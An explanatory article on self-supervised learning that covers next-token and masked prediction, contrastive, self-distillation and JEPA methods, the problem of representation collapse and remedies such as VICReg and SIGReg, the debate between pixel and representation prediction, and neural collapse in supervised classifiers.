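# Self-supervised learning: how systems learn structure without labels, and what this shows about how abilities emerge

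## What does it mean to learn without labels?

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning system on correct answers taken from its own input. A program hides a word of a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and the system tries to fill the gap. The program then checks the guess against the part it hid. Large language models such as GPT and Claude go through the first and longest stage of their training this way, as do many networks that process images. The older method needs a label for every example, meaning an answer that someone adds to the data, such as the word "cat" attached to a photograph.

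A network trained only to fill gaps in text learns a wide range of abilities that nobody listed in advance. It picks up enough grammar, facts and arithmetic that developers can turn it into a translator or a programming assistant with comparatively little further training.

### Networks, losses and representations

A neural network is made of many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its adjustable weights and puts out one number, which other units use. Language models have from under a billion to many trillions of adjustable numbers, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

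Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a formula that compares the network's output with a target and returns a number that is higher when the output is worse. A procedure called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The process repeats with new batches of examples, across billions or trillions of words.

Take the sentence "the cat sat on the ...". A language model puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the training text the next word is "mat", so the loss is

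loss = −log₂ p("mat" | "the cat sat on the")

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is measured in bits. It is about 6.6 bits if the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.01, 2 bits at 0.25, 1 bit at 0.5, and 0 at certainty. Gradient descent changes the weights so that "mat" becomes more probable after this context, and because the probabilities must add up to one, some other words become less probable. The correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and a book of 100,000 words provides roughly 100,000 such training examples.

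The loss uses a logarithm so that the losses on individual tokens add up to the loss on a whole text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The total loss on a book is close to the number of bits a computer would need to store the book if it used the model to compress it. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text one letter at a time, telling them the right letter after each miss. He used the results to estimate how much information written English carries. Jurafsky and Martin present the training of language models as the same guessing game, with a network making the guesses.

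*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenAI's first GPT model and reported a perplexity of 18.4 per token on a collection of books. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so this is a loss of about 4.2 bits. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens. Guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would have given a loss of about 15.3 bits. No model can reach zero loss, because a phrase like "the cat sat on the" can be followed by "sofa" as well as "mat", and even an ideal predictor has to spread its probabilities.

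Between input and output, the network computes other lists of numbers. A list that stands for the input, or part of it, in later steps is called a representation or embedding, and the network or part of the network that produces it is called an encoder. Inputs with similar uses tend to get similar lists. In a plot that Jurafsky and Martin print, "sweet" lies near "honey", "juice" and "candy", and farther from "fried" and "soup". These positions are a by-product of lowering the loss, and no one sets them by hand. In work on language, "encoder" often has a narrower meaning. Jurafsky and Martin use it for models that return a vector for each token and do not write text, unlike "decoders" such as GPT, which do. In the wider sense, a decoder also encodes, since it has to compute representations before it can predict anything.

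### Where the signal comes from

"Learning without labels" is a loose phrase. It becomes more precise if we ask where the number used to correct the system comes from. Suppose a laboratory has a million photographs of animals.

| Kind of training | Source of the signal | What happens with the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | A person's answer for each example | Annotators mark each photograph "cat", "dog" and so on; the loss compares the network's guess with the mark |
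| Classical unsupervised | A criterion over the whole collection, with no right answer for any one example | An algorithm sorts the photographs into groups so that each lies close to its group's average |
| Self-supervised | Another part or version of the same input | The network predicts a hidden patch from the rest of the picture |
| Reinforcement | A score for what the system did | The network writes a caption, and a rater or a program grades it |

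A label and a reward both come from outside, but they carry different amounts of information. The label "cat" gives the right answer, but a reward of zero for a wrong solution to a math problem shows only that the solution was wrong, so the system has to find the right one by trying others.

The approach in the second row is the oldest. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, trace it to Karl Pearson, who fitted a mixture of bell curves to data in 1894. This is density estimation, which means finding a formula that gives high probability to the sort of data one has observed. Clustering by the k-means algorithm followed in the 1960s. It places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.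 According to Kittler and colleagues, such methods aim to discover structure in the data, whereas self-supervised learning aims to learn representations that transfer to other uses.

Self-supervised and unsupervised learning overlap. Next-token prediction is a kind of density estimation, since it assigns a probability to every possible text, and Radford and colleagues called their procedure "unsupervised pre-training". Some self-supervised methods for images work by clustering, and Kittler and colleagues point out that these methods have to learn the target along with the network, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed target. Lao (2026), in *Position*, treats self-supervised learning as a subset of unsupervised learning, distinguished by the explicit signals it constructs from the data. Because usage varies, it is safer to classify a method by where its targets come from than by its name.

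Learning "without external signals" therefore means only that nobody supplies an answer or a score for the individual example. People still wrote the text, took the photographs and chose which to keep, and a researcher decided what to hide, which is why Lao argues that the absence of labels is not the absence of human supervision. The data can also contain answers. The web is full of questions with answers underneath and reviews that end in a star rating, and a model that predicts the next token on such pages gets something very close to labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin explain a language model's ability to answer questions partly by the lists of frequently asked questions in its training text. The model learns those answers through the same loss as every other token, without anyone having picked them out as lessons.

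### Pretraining and what comes after

Pretraining means training a model on a stand-in task, then adapting it to real uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of general-purpose models, gives two reasons why self-supervised tasks suit pretraining. First, annotation costs money, which limits the size of labelled datasets. Second, predicting pieces of the input gives a network more to learn from each example than choosing from a short list of categories does.

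A pretrained language model continues text, which is different from following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since a page that contains one such request may well be a list of them, but it is useless as an answer.

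Post-training deals with this, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The loss is the same as in the cat example, computed only on the response, but the training is supervised because someone assembled the demonstrations for this purpose. In preference alignment, people or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes that response more probable and the other less so. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

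A publicly available assistant has been through several kinds of training, and not all of its abilities come from the first stage, self-supervised pretraining. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report of that name. The clearest evidence about what self-supervised learning can do therefore comes from models that have only been pretrained.

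### How researchers test a representation

Researchers judge a self-supervised model by whether its representations help with a downstream task it was not trained on, rather than by its loss on hidden words or patches. They have three usual ways to test this.

The most austere is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and computes the representation z of each image in a labelled set. On top of these goes the simplest possible classifier. For each class k it computes a score

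score_k = w_k · z + b_k

that is, a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. Only the weights w and the constants b learn from the labels. A classifier this weak can do little by itself, so if it tells cats from dogs on new photographs, the encoder must already have laid the two out in a way that a flat boundary separates. A good score does not show that the network uses the distinction in its own predictions. A bad one does not show that the information is missing either, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

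Few-shot classification tests whether a few labels are enough for a task. A researcher might take five labelled images of each class, average their representations, and assign each new image to the class with the nearest average. With so few labels, performance depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. Few-shot prompting is a different method, in which the examples go into a language model's prompt and no weights change. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still help, and conclude that the examples help mainly by making the task and its format clear. If so, the prompt brings out an ability more than it teaches one.

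Fine-tuning continues to train every weight in the network, now on labelled data. It usually gives the best results but the least clear evidence of what the network learned in pretraining, because the final score also reflects what it learned from the labels. In *BERT* (2018), Google's paper on a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, Devlin, Chang and colleagues adapted the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a layer with three weights for each of the 1,024 numbers in the representation, or about 3,000 new weights on a network of 340 million. But fine-tuning also changed all 340 million existing weights, using hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs.

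Radford and colleagues partly separated the two contributions by copying only some of the pretrained layers and starting the rest from scratch. Each additional copied layer helped, and copying all of them improved results by up to 9 percentage points on the same sentence-pair task. But on a similar dataset with only 2,490 labelled examples, their model reached 56 percent, below the 61.7 percent of an earlier system.

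Different tests can also give conflicting results for a single model. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that BERT's single vector for a whole sentence is not a meaningful representation of it before fine-tuning. A linear probe on that vector would make BERT look poor, although BERT set records with fine-tuning. Any claim that one method learns better representations than another should therefore name the test used.

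### From autoencoders to BERT

Methods that make their own training targets existed before the name "self-supervised learning" was applied to them. An autoencoder, which dates from the early years of neural networks, compresses its input into a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. The loss is the difference between the original and the copy. The Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995, has two networks. One infers hidden causes from data, the other generates data from hidden causes, and each provides training targets for the other.

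Hinton had by then tried an approach that rebuilds nothing. In 1992 Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, set out to replace the "external teacher" of ordinary training with signals from inside the network. Two small modules looked at neighbouring patches of a stereogram, a pair of random dot patterns, one for each eye, in which depth exists only as a slight shift between the two. Training pushed the modules towards outputs a and b that agreed. Becker and Hinton measured the agreement as

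I = ½ log [ V(a + b) / V(a − b) ]

where V is the variance over the training cases. The value is high when the two outputs differ little from each other and yet vary a great deal from case to case, so two modules that both put out a constant gain nothing. What neighbouring patches of a curved surface have in common is depth, and the network came to compute it with no prior knowledge of a third dimension. The statistics behind this are older still. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, follow the search for what two sets of measurements share back to Harold Hotelling, who in 1936 looked for the combinations of reading and arithmetic scores in schoolchildren that correlate most strongly. Today's methods differ chiefly in manufacturing the two views from one example.

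According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, self-supervised training dominated the early days of deep learning, in the mid-2000s, then lost ground to supervised training for about a decade as labelled datasets grew. It came back in work on language. Word vectors, popular from about 2013, represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur around it. Each word had only one list, so "bank" had the same representation beside a river as in a loan agreement. Later models represented words in context.

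In June 2018, Radford and colleagues released GPT, which they had trained on over 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned on labelled data. It had the best results to date on 9 of 12 tasks. In October, Devlin and colleagues released BERT. They hid 15 percent of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, trained the network to restore them, and set new records on eleven tasks. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, self-supervised language modelling went from a "subarea" of the field to its "substrate" from 2019, meaning that other work was now built on it. With 175 billion weights against GPT-2's 1.5 billion, GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt. The same survey describes this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

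## How is a training signal made from the data itself?

A network can learn from unlabeled data by guessing a hidden part of the input. This works well for words because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every entry. Images and video have no such vocabulary, and researchers have developed four families of methods for training on them without labels. One predicts missing input, as GPT and BERT do. The other three (contrastive learning, self-distillation and joint-embedding prediction) compare representations with each other. All three can collapse, meaning the network gives every input the same output.

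### Predicting missing input

Next-token prediction scores a guess at every position in a text, and a model that gets good at it picks up a great deal about language and the world on the way. BERT scores only the positions it hid. If M is the set of hidden tokens, then

loss = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(token i | visible tokens), summed over i in M

BERT gets a training signal from only 15 percent of the text, and it has no natural way to write a sentence from left to right.

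The masked autoencoder, or MAE, which He and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to photographs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, describe its design and then revise it. Take an image of 256 by 256 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 16 by 16. The program hides 75 percent of them, so the encoder receives only 64 patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then takes the encoder's output plus a placeholder for each of the 192 hidden patches, and puts out pixel values. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches:

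loss = (1/|M|) Σ ‖predicted patch i − true patch i‖², summed over i in M

The program hides far more of an image than BERT hides of a text because neighbouring patches look alike, so the network could fill a few gaps by copying the patches around them. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

Even when 75 percent of patches are hidden, a model can sometimes fill in single patches by copying from visible ones nearby. Yang and colleagues hid the same share in blocks of two by two patches, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose by 19 percentage points. The test labelled each image according to its nearest neighbours in the representation, with no training on labels. Blocks of eight by eight did badly because the visible part of the picture no longer determined what was missing.

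### Pulling two views together and pushing others away

Contrastive learning rebuilds nothing. The program takes a batch of photographs and makes two altered versions of each by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. The two versions of one photograph form a positive pair, and the other photographs in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder computes a representation of every version, and the program measures how similar two representations are by the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

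loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the positive pair, the sⱼ are the similarities to the negatives, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is the next-token loss again, with natural logarithms. The network sits a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is the other view of the same photograph.

Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have 0.1 and 0.0. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^0 = 1. The positive pair's share of the total is 6.05/8.27 ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are e^9 ≈ 8,103, e^1 ≈ 2.72 and 1, and the loss is about 0.0005, so the example hardly changes the weights. If the first negative's similarity were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the loss at the lower temperature would be about 0.31. The lower the temperature,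 the closer a negative's similarity must be to the positive pair's to add much to the loss.

SimCLR and MoCo, both from 2020, are the classic methods of this kind. According to the survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), they produced representations competitive with supervised ones, but their practical demands increased the computation needed and led researchers to look for alternatives. The loss also treats every other photograph as a negative, so it pushes apart even two pictures of the same breed of dog.

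### Learning from a slower copy

BYOL, which DeepMind published in 2020, did away with negatives. It keeps two copies of the encoder, a student with weights θ and a teacher with weights ξ. The student sees one view of an image, the teacher sees the other, and a small extra network q, the predictor, tries to turn the student's output into the teacher's:

loss = ‖ q(student(view 1)) − sg(teacher(view 2)) ‖²

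with both outputs scaled to length 1. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the teacher's output as a fixed number and changes only the student and the predictor. After each step the teacher drifts towards the student:

ξ ← m·ξ + (1 − m)·θ

With m = 0.99, the teacher is roughly an average of the last hundred students.

Meta's DINO (2021) kept the student and teacher and changed the comparison. Both networks spread probability over a long list of slots that have no assigned meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution:

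loss = −Σ p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k), summed over slots k

The program subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores so that no slot scores highest for every image, and sharpens the distribution so that the probability does not spread evenly over all slots. DINO's successors have largely replaced the 2020 methods. According to *DIME* (2026), a paper on facial images, DINOv2 added the prediction of masked patches, and DINOv3 added a technique that keeps patch-level features from degrading in long training runs. Yang and colleagues, who favour a rival approach, call DINO and its extensions the usual choice for a ready-made image encoder.

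### Predicting representations

In 2022 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The image version, I-JEPA, followed in 2023. It hides parts of a picture as MAE does, but takes its targets from a slow teacher, as BYOL does. The student encodes a visible block of the image. The teacher encodes the whole image. A predictor g then receives the student's output and the position of a hidden patch t, and predicts the teacher's representation of that patch:

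loss = (1/|T|) Σ ‖ g(student(visible block), position t) − sg(teacher(image) at t) ‖², summed over t in T

This loss does not use pixel values, and the method does not need hand-picked distortions such as recolouring. V-JEPA applied the method to video, followed by V-JEPA 2 in 2025 and then V-JEPA 2.1. *JEPA-WAM* (2026), a robotics paper, uses V-JEPA 2.1 for its detailed spatial features.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, stripped the design down. Their method has no teacher, no stop-gradient and no predictor. It takes two large crops and six small ones from each image, averages the embeddings of the large crops to get a centre μ, and penalises the distance of every crop from that centre:

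agreement = (1/V) Σ ‖ μ − z_v ‖², summed over the V crops

Despite the name, this is closer to the "pull together" half of contrastive learning than to I-JEPA, since nothing predicts a hidden part from a visible one. The families are in fact not very far apart. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, write the main image methods that work on representations as one weighted sum:

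total = α · (agreement between views) + β · (prediction of hidden patches) + γ · (penalty on badly spread representations)

SimCLR and BYOL have β = 0, and I-JEPA has α = 0. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that a good method needs all three terms, though they tested this only with a very small network on a small dataset.

### Why a constant output would win

With only the agreement term, the loss is ‖f(view 1) − f(view 2)‖², and an encoder can easily make it zero by giving the same output, such as (0.3, 0.7), for every picture. Two views of a cat then get the same representation, but so do a cat and a truck, which makes the representation useless.

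Adding a predictor does not remove the trivial solution. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that a constant encoder, paired with a predictor that always outputs the same constant, brings both the agreement loss and the hidden-patch loss to exactly zero. MAE and GPT do not have this problem because they cannot alter their targets, so a network that predicts the same grey patch everywhere is wrong nearly everywhere.

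Collapse can also begin late in training. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained networks on small images of digits and objects to place each image near a representation of its label, while the label representations were also free to move. Accuracy on the training set rose sharply and then fell as the label representations merged, even though the loss kept falling. In the mathematical version of the experiment, no collapse occurs if every example can be placed near its label, but a small share of examples that cannot fit consistently is enough to start a slow contraction of the representations after the early gains. The experiment is tiny and uses labels, but it shows why a falling loss does not rule out collapse.

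Partial collapse is harder to spot. An encoder may output 256 numbers per image that vary along only 20 independent directions, which researchers call dimensional collapse. They look for it by measuring the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary appreciably.

### Putting a price on collapse

One group of remedies, which includes negatives, changes the loss so that a constant encoder no longer scores well. If all outputs are identical, every similarity is 1, and the three-way example above gives a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at any temperature, against 0.31 for the healthy encoder. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe how the push from negatives weakens as the representations draw together. The cosine between two identical vectors is already at its maximum, so a small change to either barely moves it and the gradient is close to zero. Negatives guard against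 complete collapse better than they guard against the gradual loss of dimensions.

VICReg and Barlow Twins, both from 2021, put the penalty on the statistics of the batch. VICReg adds two terms to the agreement loss. For representations of d numbers,

variance term = (1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − std(zᵢ))

covariance term = (1/d) Σ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)², summed over i ≠ j

A constant encoder has a standard deviation of zero in every slot and pays the full variance penalty. An encoder that copies one useful number into all d slots passes the variance test and pays under the covariance term. Barlow Twins gets a similar effect from a single table of correlations, where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation across the batch between number i of one view and number j of the other:

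loss = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ², with i ≠ j in the second sum

This is a many-dimensional analogue of Becker and Hinton's 1992 objective, which also rewarded outputs that agreed with each other but varied across inputs. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to abandon contrastive methods for regularised ones, which have an explicit penalty of this type.

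Variances and covariances do not fully describe a distribution. Suppose z₁ is drawn from a standard bell curve and a coin toss decides whether z₂ equals z₁ or −z₁. Both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero. Yet z₂ is always z₁ or −z₁, so every point lies on one of two crossing lines. Along the diagonal, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is exactly zero for half the points, so its distribution is not a bell curve.

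### SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun's remedy, published in November 2025, looks along many such directions at once. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same bell-curve profile in every direction. It rests on the Cramér–Wold theorem: if every one-dimensional shadow of a cloud is a standard bell curve, the cloud is an isotropic Gaussian. At each training step the program

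1. draws a set of random directions (Balestriero and LeCun suggest 1,024);
2. projects every representation in the batch onto each direction, which leaves one number s per image and direction;
3. measures, for each direction, how far these numbers are from a standard bell curve;
4. averages the result over the directions and adds it to the loss.

The measurement in step 3 is a statistical test that Epps and Pulley published in 1983. For N images it is

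T = N ∫ | φ(t) − e^(−t²/2) |² e^(−t²/2) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(i·t·sₙ)

The function φ averages a wave of frequency t over the sample, and for a standard bell curve it equals e^(−t²/2). If the encoder maps everything to zero, φ(t) is 1 at every frequency, and the integral gives T ≈ 0.41·N, or about 105 for a batch of 256 images. A sample drawn from a standard bell curve scores about 1.06 on average, and this gap keeps the encoder from collapsing.

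Balestriero and LeCun chose this test over simpler ones for practical reasons. Matching the mean, the variance and a few higher moments does not pin down a distribution, and the gradients of high moments become unstable. Tests that sort the numbers are awkward to run across many processors. The gradient of the Epps–Pulley test has a fixed bound, and its cost grows only in proportion to the batch. The full LeJEPA loss is then

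loss = (1 − λ) · agreement + λ · SIGReg

with λ = 0.05 as the suggested setting. Balestriero and LeCun start training with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) climbs from a low value. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) advises against one for its own networks, on the ground that a warm-up would let the prediction term collapse the representation before SIGReg takes hold.

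The argument for a Gaussian shape assumes that nobody knows the downstream task in advance. If a representation varies much more in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights is more biased, and a probe without that penalty has weights that vary more from one labelled sample to the next. Equal spread in all directions avoids both problems. For classifiers based on nearby points, Balestriero and LeCun show that the best shape is specifically the Gaussian. These are worst-case results, however, and real tasks have structure that an uneven representation may suit better.

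Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, make that objection and a more damaging one, that SIGReg does not enforce its own target. They built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to score as well as possible. SIGReg accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, along with 90 percent of the batches confined to 32 dimensions. The reason is sampling noise. When representations fill only r of their d dimensions, their variance differs from one random direction to another, and those differences have a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or about 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. But the measured variance of N samples from a perfect Gaussian also fluctuates, with a variance of about 2/N, or 0.008 for 256 images, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Testing more directions does not help, because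 neither effect depends on the number of directions. With 1,024 images the noise falls to 0.002, and the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

The agreement term also pushes the representations away from a Gaussian. Different crops of an image that could belong to two classes get scattered representations, and the easiest way to reduce the scatter is to shorten the vectors. Ambiguous images therefore end up with short vectors, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian a vector's length is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari's replacement, PolarReg, controls the lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet it matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in about a fifth of the training passes. So SIGReg rules out the constant encoder, but it is guaranteed to produce a full Gaussian only in a limit that ordinary batches do not reach.

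### Why stop-gradient works at all

Surprisingly, BYOL and I-JEPA usually avoid collapse even though their losses don't penalize it. A constant encoder would have zero loss under both.

Yao and colleagues point out that stop-gradient changes the weight updates but not the loss. The weights no longer move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so they need not end up at a minimum. When Yao and colleagues added a stop-gradient and a one-layer projection to their digit experiment, accuracy stayed high, the loss no longer fell as low as before, and the label representations stayed a finite distance apart. This was a single run of 200 passes through the data, and they note that a rare collapse could still happen.

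De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, offer a more exact condition. Their idea survives being cut down to one weight. Let the encoder multiply its input by w and the predictor multiply the result by p, and let the teacher have the same weight w. Write a for the average square of the masked input and c for the average product of the masked input and the full one. Gradient descent with a stop-gradient then changes w at the rate

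dw/dt = w · p · (c − p·a)

Collapse means w = 0. If c/(p·a) is above 1, a small w grows and the encoder avoids collapse. If it is below 1, w shrinks to zero. With a = 1 and c = 0.8, a predictor that starts at p = 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6, so the encoder learns. Starting at p = 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, so the encoder collapses.

A real network has one such ratio for each pair of a data direction and a predictor direction, and the number of ratios above 1 limits how many dimensions the representation can gain. Masking changes c and a, and the predictor's starting scale changes p. The teacher's speed affects how quickly the encoder escapes or collapses, but not which one happens. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary in more than 800 small models trained on tabular data.

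Experimental results fit that fairly well. SimSiam, a simplification of BYOL, still learns without the slow teacher, though it keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun report that image models of this type fall to chance accuracy without the predictor and the teacher, unless SIGReg replaces them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues add that a slow teacher cannot bring a student out of a collapsed state it has settled into, since the teacher converges to the same weights.

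The explanation is still partial because it describes a linear network close to the collapsed state. It covers the escape from collapse at the start of training, but explains little about the long period of training that follows or why the surviving features are useful. In other theories, the predictor acts as a hidden variance penalty, or the teacher and stop-gradient keep the predictor's directions separate. De Melo Costa and colleagues themselves write that nobody has fully characterised the original JEPA loss under realistic training. Many practitioners add further safeguards against collapse. C-JEPA, for example, adds VICReg's penalties to I-JEPA, as *PhiJEPA* (2026) notes.

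### Pixels or representations?

Predicting representations can lead to collapse, which cannot happen when predicting pixels. LeCun has argued most insistently for predicting representations anyway, most recently in a keynote at ECCV 2026, a major computer-vision conference. *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited translation by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, introduces his view with the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, and the current frame does not contain that information. In his Brown slides, which have the same title as the keynote, LeCun writes that generative architectures "must predict every detail in the data", while JEPAs can ignore what is irrelevant or unpredictable. He grants that generative prediction works very well for text.

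Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The guess with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and no amount of training can reduce that error below 0.25. The same averaging across a whole frame produces the blurry video predictions that LeCun and his collaborators published in 2016. A generative model can avoid the blur by picking one outcome at random, as today's image and video generators do, but it still has to model unpredictable detail. A JEPA can leave such detail out of its representation.

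As French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports, LeCun told another audience that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". He has a stake in this claim, since his company, AMI Labs, is building on JEPAs. Results from December 2025 by Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta's research laboratory, make such a sweeping claim hard to accept. Their model, Pixio, is an MAE with larger hidden blocks, a deeper decoder and extra summary tokens, trained on two billion web images. On indoor depth estimation it had an error of 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3, with a smaller encoder. It also did better on robot control and about equally well on labelling the regions of an image. It did worse than DINOv3 on ImageNet classification with a linear probe, but ImageNet pictures made up about a tenth of DINOv3's training data.

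Pixio's designers accept part of the complaint about wasted capacity. In the original MAE with a 32-layer encoder, the most useful features are found around layer 20. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the small decoder cannot reconstruct all the pixels by itself, so the later encoder layers end up doing some of that work. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 layers raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3 to 55.8 percent. A decoder that was both deep and wide did worse, perhaps because it learned some of what the encoder should have learned. Much of the waste therefore came from MAE's design and can be moved into the decoder, which researchers discard.

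Supporters of pixel prediction also object in principle to joint-embedding methods, because somebody has to choose which distortions the method learns to ignore, and that choice builds human preferences into the representation. For example, a method trained to treat a recoloured photograph as the same photograph will tend to lose information about colour. Pixel prediction doesn't require anyone to make that choice.

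Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when each side is right, for linear models that they could solve exactly. Suppose a feature has variance v in the data and the distortions add variance s to it. Joint embedding ranks features by v/(v + s), the share that survives distortion. Reconstruction ranks them by v/√(v + s), which favours whatever is large. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

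| Feature | v | s | Joint-embedding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Strong changes in lighting, which the distortions imitate | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Faint sensor noise, which the distortions leave alone | 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If the representation has room for only one feature, reconstruction keeps the lighting and joint embedding keeps the sensor noise. Each method learns the shape instead if the feature it kept is removed from the data. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant part of the data is weak and good distortions are hard to find, and joint embedding otherwise. They expect joint embedding to be the better choice for most real images.

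They tested this on deep networks by corrupting ImageNet pictures with pixelation, noise and blur. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, MAE lost about 25 percent of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL. The test used linear probes and the 2021 version of MAE, so the result may not hold for Pixio.

The disagreement is about which details are irrelevant, and that depends on the task. Fine texture helps in judging how far away a wall is but gets in the way of telling cats from dogs. The abstract of *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) calls representation targets "far superior" in vision, which holds better for tasks like recognizing animals than for tasks like judging distance. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), several recent methods add a patch-by-patch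 reconstruction loss to a joint-embedding loss to improve results on tasks that need an answer for every part of the image.

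## How does it compare with training on labels?

Labels determine in advance which details of a photograph matter. If annotators mark every picture "cat" or "dog", the network can discard the breed, the sofa and the time of day without raising its loss. A self-supervised network usually has to keep more detail, because the category alone is not enough to fill in a hidden patch or match one crop of a picture to another.

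*Self-Supervision Can Be a Good Few-Shot Learner* (2022) describes the difference using mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits that knowing A gives about B. For an image X with label Y and representation Z, supervised training raises I(Z; Y), whereas self-supervised training aims to raise I(Z; X). A label that picks one of 1,000 equally common classes carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so a classifier could score perfectly on ImageNet while keeping only about 10 bits of information about each picture.

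### When a class becomes a single point

Classifiers go a long way towards that minimum. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven standard image datasets, and carried on after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. In this late phase the representations of all training images in a class drew together until they nearly coincided. The class averages also settled at equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. For C classes the cosine of that angle is

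cos = −1/(C − 1)

which gives 120 degrees for three classes and almost exactly a right angle for 1,000. In the end the networks simply chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse and counted it as a benefit, since accuracy on new images improved over the same period.

Collapsing each labelled group to a single point can hurt performance on other tasks. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, imagine a network trained only to sort ten kinds of image into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each group. If each group collapses to one point, a later classifier that has to name the kind receives only two different inputs. It can be right about only one kind in each group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20 percent.

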